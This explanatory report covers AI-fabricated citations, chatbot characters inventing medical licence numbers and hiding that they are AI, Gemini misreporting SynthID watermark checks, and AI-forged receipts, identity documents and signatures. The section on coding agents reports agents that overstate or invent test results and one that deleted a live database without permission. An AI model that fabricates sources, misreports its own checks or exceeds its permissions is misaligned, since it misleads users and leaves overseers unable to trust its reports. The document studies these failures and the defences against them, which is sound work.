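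Other fabrications are cruder. A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, cited an article on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson". Xu and colleagues could not find the article anywhere. In *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Maiberg (2026) reported on invented researchers whose names turn up repeatedly, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

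Models seem to make up these references anew. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the fabricated references from 50 published passages and gave the passages to models. The models rarely produced the same fake reference, and their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the original fake titles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Memorisation therefore explains little here, although it explains some copied pictures.

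### How often models do it

Rates vary so widely between models that no single figure describes language models in general. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the share of invalid references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a Tencent model. Among the ten models Naser tested, the rate ranged from 11% to 57%. The wording and length of the request also affect the rate. GPT-5 fabricated 51% of its references when Xu and colleagues asked for blocks of 10 to 30. The smaller GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate in Naser's test, but it also gave far fewer references than most of the other models.

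The newest of these tests, by Topaz and colleagues, gave models released up to May 2026 a set of 69 biomedical passages, each missing one reference. None of the models could search the web. Overall, 55% of responses cited a paper that does not exist. Among responses from the five models released in 2026, 35% cited a nonexistent paper and only 32% were correct in every field. When a response cited a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was correct only about half the time. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented.

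Two of the 26 models often declined to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of prompts, explaining that it could not supply reliable details, and had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10% of all responses. When it did give a reference, it fabricated it 21% of the time. So a model can learn to decline, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, without learning exactly when it should.

### How many reach the published record

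These tests measure what models produce before any author has checked it. To find out what remains in papers that researchers post or publish, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before formal review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Software looked up each cited title in two scholarly databases, set aside references to websites and other non-academic sources, retried titles it had probably misread, and finally searched Google Scholar.

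Some real references still had no match, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the unmatched share before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the later rise above that level as fabricated. If 100 of every 10,000 references went unmatched before and 139 do now, they would estimate that 39 of them, or 0.39% of all references, are fabricated. This method does not identify which references those are.

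In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The software checked only titles, so the estimate misses references that pair a real title with invented authors. The estimate could also be too high if researchers now cite more work that the databases have not yet indexed, although the Google Scholar search reduces that risk. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the link to language models but does not prove it for any one paper.

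Smaller audits identify the individual references, and they too show a sharp rise:

- Sakai and colleagues checked 17,842 papers from ACL, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and two sister conferences. They confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.
- GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported 100 cases in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025.
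- Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared four supercomputing conferences. They found no untraceable references in 2021, and 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in those of 2026.

An untraceable reference does not prove that a chatbot wrote it. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences and found invalid references in 1.6% of the papers from 2025, compared with an average of 0.9% in the previous five years. A 2022 security paper, for example, cited an article that was missing from the proceedings named in the reference. People also copy each other's errors. A garbled reference to AugMix, a real paper, appeared in 16 of the papers examined.

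Most affected papers contain only a few fabrications. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched grew by 0.1 points. Some cases are extreme, such as a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few reckless authors cannot account for the total.

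### Who gets false credit

Many invented references also have invented authors. Zhao and colleagues found that names in fabricated arXiv references were 22% less likely than others to match a real researcher. The names that did match belonged to researchers with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those credited in comparable real references, and they were somewhat more likely to be male. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that picks probable names, since prominent researchers appear most often in its training data.

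The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. This may matter more for careers than the bias in the fake references, because there are many more real references and checking that a work exists will not reveal the bias.

Occasionally the supposed author learns of a fabricated citation. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that an editor at *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah S. Richardson in March 2026 about one involving her work. A feature in *Nature* (2026) reports that a researcher named Cabanac found a reference that resembled his 2021 preprint. The reference named *Nature* as the journal, though he had never formally published the work, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

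People who cite nonexistent papers tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, last-named authors whose papers contained such citations had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers. Newcomers may not know a field well enough to recognise that a cited paper doesn't exist. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of these citations, and they have fewer colleagues to notice a mistake.

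### Why reviewers miss them

Few peer reviewers look up the references in a paper. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 77% of reviewers admitted to not checking references thoroughly, and 42% of authors to pasting in reference data without checking it.

Spot checks are unlikely to catch fabrications this sparse. The median paper in the ACL audit had 39 references. A reviewer who looks up 5 of 40 has a 12.5% chance of finding the only fake. Knowing the literature helps only in the reviewer's own specialty, and a reviewer who recognises the journal and the authors may be quicker to trust a reference.

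Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85% of those references were still there.

### Invented cases in court

Courts encountered the problem early. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and a co-author, uses the $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca* as an example. The paper was a precursor to the argument about facts seen once. By November 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 decisions worldwide that dealt with AI-invented material in court filings. In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported that even Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, had attributed errors in a court filing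 to AI hallucinations.

Some judges have imposed or recommended harsher penalties than the one in *Mata*. In *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac*, a magistrate judge in Indiana recommended in February 2025 that a lawyer pay $15,000 for filing three briefs that cited nonexistent cases, though the district judge later reduced it to $6,000. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment had evidently failed to deter others.

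An invented case is usually more likely to be caught than an invented paper, because the opposing side has a reason to look it up. Checking still costs money, and Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that judges spend considerable resources on it and that the problem disadvantages people who represent themselves. In its tests, free and cheap models were probably not improving on legal questions. AI agents that check citations were improving, but they still made too many errors for such high-stakes work, and restricted access to legal databases limits what they can verify.

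### Searching and looking things up

A chatbot that searches the web no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30% on a test with questions on law, research, medicine and programming. But a model with a search tool may still write from memory. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning search on.

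In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with search access to write complete references for 931 real papers, given each paper's title and authors. The models got 84% of the fields right, but only 51% of the references were entirely correct. Field accuracy was 93% for famous papers and 65% for recent ones. Missing details were far more common than invented ones. Because all the papers were real, the test doesn't measure how often models invent papers.

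Rao and Callison-Burch then had the models revise each reference against a record fetched directly from a bibliographic database. The share of fully correct references rose to 78%, and fewer than 1% of fields got worse. Letting the models search and revise in a single step worked less well. Software should therefore copy the details from the record, so that the model has as little chance as possible to retype them.

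Looking up references can also catch fabrications after the fact, but it produces false alarms. The software used by Xu and colleagues flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references. When people checked these, 51% were real, 19% were websites or other non-academic sources, and 29% were invalid. The work took 16 assistants about a month. Chatbots could not replace them, because they did worse than random guessing. The 13 models averaged 38% accuracy when asked to judge 100 references, half of them invalid.

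Agreement between models is a better guide. When at least three models gave the same reference in Naser's test, it was real 96% of the time. However, this method would discard many genuine references to obscure works. Google Scholar increasingly lists nonexistent works because published papers cite them, so a careful check has to find the work itself rather than an entry that only records citations.

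Some researchers expect wholly invented references to disappear. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce one and failed, although its references still had wrong authors and invalid DOIs. On 28 November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Topaz and colleagues found a 35% rate in 2026 models, but they tested the models with search switched off, so their result is compatible with this view if most people use chatbots that search. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, attributes almost all the fabrications to general-purpose chatbots used without search. But the number of invented references in published papers was still rising in 2025, after search had become common, and papers written with older tools will keep appearing for some time.

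### Penalties and rules

Rules that rely on authors to disclose their use of AI have achieved little. All four supercomputing conferences studied by Bienz and colleagues required disclosure, but no author acknowledged using AI to generate references. In one paper, a reference contained a web link with a tag showing it came from ChatGPT, though the paper's authors had disclosed using AI only for help with grammar.

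Conferences and archives have since turned to sanctions. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of checking tools, cites ACL's 2026 statement on rejecting papers with hallucinated references before review, and a *Nature* report that researchers who use such references face a ban from arXiv. In October 2026, arXiv also limited authors to two submissions a month (Gooding, 2026). The cap is a response to low-quality AI papers in general. It limits how many papers a careless author can post, but does not address the references in any one paper. It also applies to careful authors, which is one reason for the debate that *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) covers.

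Penalties for fake references deter careless authors only if someone detects the fakes. If a rejection delays an author by six months and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected delay is about nine days, which may be less than the time saved by not checking. Automatically looking up the references in every submission would deter careless authors more than a harsher penalty would. Sakai and colleagues warn against punishing authors immediately, because a false reference may come from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission. An author who ignores such a tool's warnings has a much weaker excuse.

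### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can cite a real work that does not support the sentence citing it, and checking that the work exists will not reveal the error. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than fabrication and much harder to detect. Neither their audit nor the tests by Topaz and colleagues measured it.

Better lookup will not solve this problem. In a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Naboulsi, commercial legal research tools that search a database of real cases before answering still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of responses. That figure includes answers that rely on a real case for something it does not establish. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports a related weakness in models tested on real documents, which often answered correctly but pointed to the wrong place. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's recall fell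 from about 69% to 55% when it had to combine several documents.

Software can detect in seconds that a cited title does not exist. To find a misused source, someone has to read it and judge whether it supports the claim, and experts can disagree. As invented titles become rarer, misused sources will make up more of the remaining errors, and a reader who confirms only that a source exists will miss them.

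## Chatbots that claim a licence or claim to have checked something

Besides citing outside sources, a chatbot can support its answer by claiming to be a licensed professional or to have checked the facts. Both claims are conventional signals, and people who make them falsely risk prosecution or losing a job. A chatbot faces neither risk, so any penalty has to fall on the company that operates it or the person who set it up.

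### Invented licence numbers

In spring 2025, a reporter spent weeks talking to therapist characters on AI Studio, Meta's tool for making chatbots on Instagram. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes one that claimed a doctorate, a board certification, more than ten years' experience and the licence number LP94372. It then offered to guide the reporter through verifying the number on a licensing board's website. When pressed, most of the others also invented licence numbers and degrees. Inviting a check makes a claim more convincing because a human impostor would normally avoid one, but a chatbot faces no penalty if the check fails.

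Four US senators wrote to Meta that June about its chatbots' "blatant deception", according to 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*. A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked federal and state regulators to investigate Meta and Character.AI, a site where users publish characters for others to talk to.

A Pennsylvania state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry", chose a character called Emilie and said he felt sad, empty and tired. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. The character claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a Pennsylvania licence, number PS306189, which is not valid. By 17 April 2026, Emilie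 had had about 45,500 user interactions on the site.

White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, repeated the exercise with ten companion and role-playing chatbots for the news site Spotlight PA. Characters on five sites gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers, one of them "12345". Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

### Why a role produces a licence number

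Kindroid, one of the five companies, told White that its model "produces plausible-sounding output that matches the role", just as it would invent a case citation. It added that the model cannot check the medical board's register. A platform puts the character's description before the conversation, and the model continues the combined text. In training text, a psychiatrist who is asked about a licence usually says yes and may add where they trained, so the model is unlikely to produce a denial. It then fills in a licence number the way it fills in page numbers for an obscure paper, except that a fictional psychiatrist has no correct number it could have learned.

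When eWeek entered only "Therapist" as the description, Meta's tool generated a smiling middle-aged woman named "Mindful Maven". In White's test of Replika, the character's responses changed with its assigned role. At first it said it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After White told it that it was a doctor, it supplied a false licence number on request.

A visitor who finds Emilie through a search did not write the character's instructions, so they are easier to mislead than someone who has just told a character to be a doctor and knows where the claim comes from.

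### How often models in a role disclose that they are AI

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 models whose weights are openly available. Diep tested each model under six conditions, telling it to be a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner, a classical musician or an AI assistant, or giving it no instruction. Diep then asked four questions about the source and limits of the model's expertise. With 50 conversations for each combination, this gave 19,200 responses. Another program marked whether each response acknowledged being AI, directly or indirectly, even if it otherwise stayed in character.

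At least 99.8% of responses acknowledged that the model was an AI when the prompt gave it no professional role, compared with 36.2% when the prompt gave it one. The rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. For the first question, which asked how the model acquired its knowledge, the neurosurgeon rate was only 3.8%. The gap between professions is hard to interpret because the prompt described the neurosurgeon as renowned, with 25 years' experience, but said only that the adviser had helped hundreds of clients. Rates for individual models ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and larger models did not consistently disclose more.

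In a second experiment, with 12,800 responses, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and varied the wording of the prompt:

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Responses that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are" becomes "You are roleplaying as" | 12.4% |
| Adds "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Adds "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

Models can therefore disclose what they are without leaving the role. The general appeal to honesty may have achieved little because an honest neurosurgeon would also describe a surgical residency. The specific instruction worked much better on average. It raised disclosure by more than 10 percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, though disclosure fell by 8 points in one.

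Diep never asked the models outright whether they were AI, and asking might have produced more disclosure. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, did ask. It instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then put five challenges, including "Are you an AI?", to each model 20 times. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI. With 100 trials per model, a true disclosure rate of up to about 3% could still plausibly produce no disclosures.

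The persona in that study was an online partner, not a professional, and the companies have since released newer models. White's result for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is more encouraging, but White gives no trial counts. The result is also weak evidence about services that other businesses build on the same models, since those businesses can add instructions that users never see.

### New laws, lawsuits and the companies' replies

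California's governor approved Assembly Bill 489 on 11 October 2025 (LegiScan, *Assembly Bill No. 489*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developers and deployers of AI from using certain terms, letters or phrases to falsely indicate that a system has a healthcare licence, or that a licensed person is providing its advice. The ban covers a system's functionality as well as its advertising (DLA Piper, 2025), which matters because characters usually invent licence numbers in conversation. According to AGORA's *California AB 489*, licensing boards can seek injunctions, and each improper use of a term is a separate violation. A popular character could therefore produce many violations.

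Seven other states ban AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Unlike AB 489, which addresses false impressions about who is providing the service, these laws address the service itself.

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner on 1 May 2026 under an older law, the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine or offer to. The state can obtain an injunction under the act without proving that anyone was harmed. Fortune (2026) reported that the governor's office called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor. If the court accepts the state's theory, disclaimers may not protect platforms whose characters claim credentials, according to the National Law Review.

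Character.AI displays prominent warnings that anything its characters say is fiction. Kindroid told White that its terms of service describe its products as entertainment, not medical advice. Replika said it had never offered itself as a medical triage service, but had "taken measures" to address "valid concerns" in the Pennsylvania suit. The other three companies did not answer White's questions about safeguards. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubted that users take in disclaimers. Diep's experiment gives another reason for doubt, since telling a model that it was role-playing made it disclose less often. A general warning also has to outweigh a specific licence number, which the user sees when deciding whether to trust the advice.

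Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*), which complicates the case. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings warning that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer could also reverse any voluntary limit on licence claims.

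By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, and Moen lists only one substantive ruling. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims over her son's death proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The parties settled before a trial could test that distinction. A false licence number could count as an expression, because it is part of what a character says, or as a defect, because it is a predictable result of how the product works.

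CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports one lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. If that argument succeeds, a company could break the law through its chatbot's medical advice even if the chatbot never claims to be a doctor.

### A tool's result and a sentence about it

Many chatbots can use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the conversation as text. The model then writes its answer from the whole conversation, including that result. The answer usually agrees with the result, but this isn't guaranteed. A model may write "I have checked this" after a successful check, but it may write the same sentence when it never made the request, when the result is for the wrong file, or when the check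 failed.

A chatbot that misreports results weakens a good watermark detector in the same way as forgery does. If the chatbot reports one negative result in 1,000 as positive, making the detector more accurate hardly helps.

### Gemini's reports on SynthID

Google directs people who want to check an image for its SynthID watermark to its chatbot, Gemini. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Homeland Security secretary had posted the same scene less than an hour earlier, and in that version she looked composed. The news site The Intercept asked Gemini about the White House picture three times, as The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* recounts:

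1. Gemini answered that, based on SynthID's results, Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the picture. It gave the same answer for a cropped copy, and The Intercept published a story on the strength of it.
2. After Google said it could not reproduce the result, The Intercept asked again. Gemini did not mention SynthID, called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described the crying woman as stoic.
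3. Less than an hour later, Gemini answered that according to SynthID the picture was not made with Google AI.

The second answer was wrong whether or not the picture had a watermark, since the White House did not dispute that it was doctored. The answer also gave no sign that Gemini had run a check. The first and third answers cited SynthID but contradicted each other, and outsiders could not tell which was right. The detector may have reported a nonexistent watermark or missed a real one, or Gemini may have misreported a correct result. Google asked for the exact wording of the first prompt, which The Intercept had not kept, and never explained the discrepancy.

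*Warning*, Schenk's July 2026 article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes a failure in Gemini's watermark checks that anyone could reproduce. Schenk had Gemini generate a picture of a robot and animate it, then took a photograph and a short video of a person. In each of four chats, he uploaded one real item and one generated item, varying the order, and asked whether each had a SynthID watermark. Gemini answered correctly for the first item, then repeated that answer for the second, so it wrongly reported watermarks in real items and missed them in generated ones. Colleagues saw the same pattern with other files, even when the first was an image and the second a video.

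A graphic flashed up after each question to show that Gemini was contacting a verification tool, so users had some reason to believe it had run a new check, but they could not see the result. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this. The fault does not readily explain the answers The Intercept received, because in January Gemini had given different results for different files in the same chat.

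### Agents that report work they did not do

Programmers increasingly rely on models' claims to have checked something. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, may work for hours and then summarise what it did. In 2025 a user of the coding platform Replit said its agent had invented data and test results to hide failures and had deleted a live database without permission.

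*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This figure covers every kind of claim about the work, so it does not show how often agents invent tests. An earlier study that supplied some of the cases found claims about actions that agents had never performed.

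Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the same errors returned when the user restarted the server. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to handle each disputed claim. Because the sample included only claims that users had challenged, it probably underrepresents errors that are hard to spot.

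Misreporting can become far more common when a model faces pressure, a reward, weak oversight or conflicting goals. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks in which some tools failed with an explicit error message, such as a notice that a file did not exist. Each task had a neutral version and a version with such a condition added. Depending on the model, the facts were misrepresented in 2% to 24% of neutral runs and in 27% to 81% of runs with the added condition. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest neutral rate, at 2%, but its rate rose to 37% with the added condition.

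On longer tasks, where models had to keep their accounts accurate as facts changed, Grok 4.5 went from 3% to almost 100%. The tasks were built to tempt models, so these rates do not predict how often errors occur in ordinary use. But ignorance is unlikely to explain the errors, because the model had access to the evidence. Xu, Yu and colleagues used another model to judge the answers, and it agreed with people's combined judgments on 97% of a sample of 100.

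Training may encourage chatbots to claim checks they have not done. An automated evaluator that accepts a statement of success without verifying it rewards the statement instead of the work. Yang and colleagues cite a system that was trained to predict what tools would return and learned to add assurances of success. Its scores rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

### Showing the result and checking the register

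A user is safer relying on the tool's own result than on a model's description of it. The software that runs a watermark detector can display the file's name, the time and the result without passing them through the model. If Gemini's interface had done this in July, a user could have seen whether the second file had its own result. A separate page for each check also avoids mixing up files in a long conversation. OpenAI offers its SynthID detector this way, while Google had limited its standalone version to a test group of journalists and media professionals.

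For coding agents, the equivalent is a list of the commands that ran and what each returned. Few people will read a long list, but a program can compare it with the agent's report. Yang and colleagues built a program to do this, and it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. The model it uses scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. A record can prove that a test ran but not that it was the right test, and in the database example someone still had to restart the server.

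Companies that host characters could block most licence claims without consulting a register, because they know that the speaker is software. A user who is unsure should look up the licence on the issuing board's website and check that both the name and the number match. According to a post listed by PulseAugur, the San Francisco Standard reported in May 2025 that some chatbots gave real therapists' licence numbers. This can happen by chance, since if a board uses six-digit numbers and has 50,000 licence holders, one random number in 20 belongs to somebody. A character may also use a real professional's name, so the user should contact that person through details found outside the chat.

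## Generated identity documents, receipts, seals and handwritten signatures

A chatbot can invent a licence number, but an image model can now draw the whole licence, with a photograph, a seal and a signature. Until early 2025, garbled lettering showed that most such pictures were fake.

### How image models learned to write

Image models garbled lettering partly because training reduces a model's average error over the whole picture, and letters usually take up little of it. A misplaced stroke adds almost nothing to the error, even if it turns a 3 into an 8.

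On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator built into its language model GPT-4o, so one system both writes the text in an image and draws it. Some users soon made fake receipts with it, according to The Daily Dot's *‘The era of fraud is here’* (2025). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* describes generated university degrees, medical prescriptions and bank transfers.

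The first receipts had flaws. TechSpot noted overly crisp print, odd spacing and sums that did not add up. Black Dot Research's fact-check *Can fake receipts be generated on ChatGPT and used for fraud?* (2025) pointed out that the text in one widely shared example did not bend with the creases in the paper. It also found a far more realistic example, in which a user had asked ChatGPT to change the text on a photograph of a real restaurant receipt. The paper and lighting were genuine, so the model had much less to generate.

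Google's Nano Banana Pro raised similar worries about identity cards in November 2025. Harveen Singh Chadha, of the Indian company Sarvam AI, used it to make a tax card and an Aadhaar card, India's national identity card, for a fictitious "Twitterpreet Singh". According to Deccan Herald, they looked very genuine apart from a small Gemini logo in the corner. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 could replace a total or a date on a document and match the surrounding print and lighting. People shown such forgeries identified them 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

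### What a picture can contain

Better lettering makes a document look right, but much of what a document is supposed to prove depends on its material or on records kept elsewhere.

| Part | What a model can imitate | What the picture cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The arrangement and colours of a familiar form | Evidence that the issuer produced this copy |
| Typeface | Legible text in a matching style | Evidence that the text is true |
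| Seal or stamp | The design, with uneven ink | The relief of an embossed seal, or the office's record of applying it |
| Handwritten signature | The shape of a name in a person's style | The movement of the pen, or the signer's consent |
| Photograph | An invented face or a real person's | A match with the photograph the issuer holds |
| Number | The right length and pattern | A record that the issuer assigned it, and to whom |
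| Paper or card | Creases, shadows and wear | A hologram that changes as the card tilts, or engraving in the plastic |

Many document numbers include a check digit, calculated from the other digits using a published rule, to catch typing errors. A random digit is right one time in ten, and anyone can work out the correct one, so a valid check digit is poor evidence against forgery. An Aadhaar number, by contrast, is linked to personal and biometric data held outside the card, according to Business Today's *AI and fake IDs* (2025).

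Specialists can still see differences that most people miss. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) examined cards made or altered with Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen, Nano Banana and other models. The models reproduced layouts and colours but smoothed away fine security patterns and distorted microtext, the tiny print that looks like a line to the naked eye. Portraits meant to appear laser-engraved looked like grey digital photographs. Replacing a portrait often changed the texture of the whole card, including areas the model was told not to change.

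Vinogradov concluded that these models pose a limited threat to inspectors who examine materials and textures. The study relies on one expert's reading of selected examples, so it gives no error rates. Vinogradov also identified blur, compression and poor lighting as a serious gap, because they hide the details that separate a real card from a generated one. An online lender may see only a small photograph of a card that a border inspector could pick up and tilt.

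### What people and detectors notice

Receipts generated in the GPT-4o period often contained wrong sums, such as a subtotal of $24.99 for items that added up to $24.74. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI models could tell 935 generated receipts from 300 real ones. The most accurate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, classified 96% correctly and reported a wrong sum in 97% of the generated receipts. Grok 4 flagged 90% of the real receipts as fake, while Llama 4 Scout caught only 11% of the generated ones.

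Thirty people also rated how realistic the receipts looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. If a rating of 3 or below counts as "fake", they were right 80% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues asked them only about appearance, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people would do if they also checked the arithmetic.

Even Claude wrongly flagged 7% of the real receipts, which would be awkward in an accounts department. If 10 of every 1,000 expense receipts are generated, it would flag about 10 generated receipts and 69 genuine ones, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be false. Newer generators may also get the arithmetic right. Without the detections that depended on arithmetic alone, Claude's score on a measure that balances missed fakes against false alarms fell from 0.975 to 0.918. It could still use visual flaws and implausible details, such as an address in "Anytown, USA".

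People often mistake real receipts for fakes, which harms honest claimants. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people photographs of the kind submitted in consumer disputes, half of them generated. Excluding "unsure" answers, participants called 71% of the generated receipts fake, but also 51% of the real ones. They were only 1.4 times as likely to reject a generated receipt as a real one, so their verdict is weak evidence of whether a receipt is genuine.

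The four chatbots in that study erred in the other direction. They never called a real picture fake, but on average they recognised as fake only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, the model behind Nano Banana Pro. When a chatbot says a picture is real, that is therefore weak evidence that it is.

Detectors built to spot generated images do worse on documents than on other photographs. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, used the same generators to recreate 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects. With each detector set to accept 95% of the real pictures, one of the stronger detectors caught 73% of the generated non-document pictures but only 59% of the generated documents. Detectors commonly examine the centre of a picture, which on a document may be blank paper, while traces of generation tend to be concentrated around the print.

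Fu and colleagues then built a larger benchmark, with 27,000 generated documents from 13 generators. Each test had equal numbers of real and generated items, so guessing would score 50%. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2%, and the team's own detector averaged 85.3%. It examined the part of the page with the densest text. The team had trained it on documents reconstructed by part of an older Stable Diffusion model, so all 13 generators were new to it.

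The scores behind that average varied widely. The new detector scored 83.9% on documents from GPT-Image-2 but only about 60% on photographed documents that Google's Nano Banana 2 had edited. It scored 50% on Nano Banana 2's edits of documents that were digital from the start. Some older detectors did much worse than guessing on these files.

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports a detector with 95.77% accuracy on a set of GPT-Image-2 pictures, so a new generator does not defeat every detector. But whoever receives a document rarely knows which model made it, and a detector's high accuracy on one generator's images is weak evidence of how it will perform on another's.

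Some forgeries contain no generated image to analyse. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, had AI coding agents change the identity details in 47 genuine financial PDFs, all belonging to Ren. This produced 134 bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar files for three fictitious loan applicants. The agents kept the original fonts and layout and left every amount, date and balance unchanged, so the sums were still correct.

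Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing reviewed the files without knowing they had been altered. They pointed to a real trace of the forgery in only 14 of 132 judgements (10.6%). All 14 concerned mismatched identifying numbers, which the editing software had introduced. They found no real trace in the 31 files without such a mismatch. They also complained about cropped text and uneven backgrounds, but the bank's genuine statements have these features too.

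The study was very small and included no unaltered files, and Ren is affiliated with Scam.AI, a fraud detection company. The reviewers received $25 or $30 each, and Ren and colleagues did not record how long the reviewers spent. The result does not show how often lenders accept forged statements, but it gives a reason to compare the numbers across an applicant's files before studying their appearance, and to ask the bank when the numbers agree.

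### Handwritten signatures

Anyone with a picture of a real signature can forge it on a scanned document without AI by pasting it into the file. Exact copies can be detected because nobody signs exactly the same way twice, but a generative model can avoid them by producing a new version of the signature each time.

*AuthSig* (2025), a paper on preventing the reuse of scanned signatures, describes a system that generates signatures in a person's handwriting. The system separates the structure of the characters, which stays the same whenever a person signs, from the personal variations in how they write. A diffusion model then draws a signature that preserves the structure and the signer's identity.

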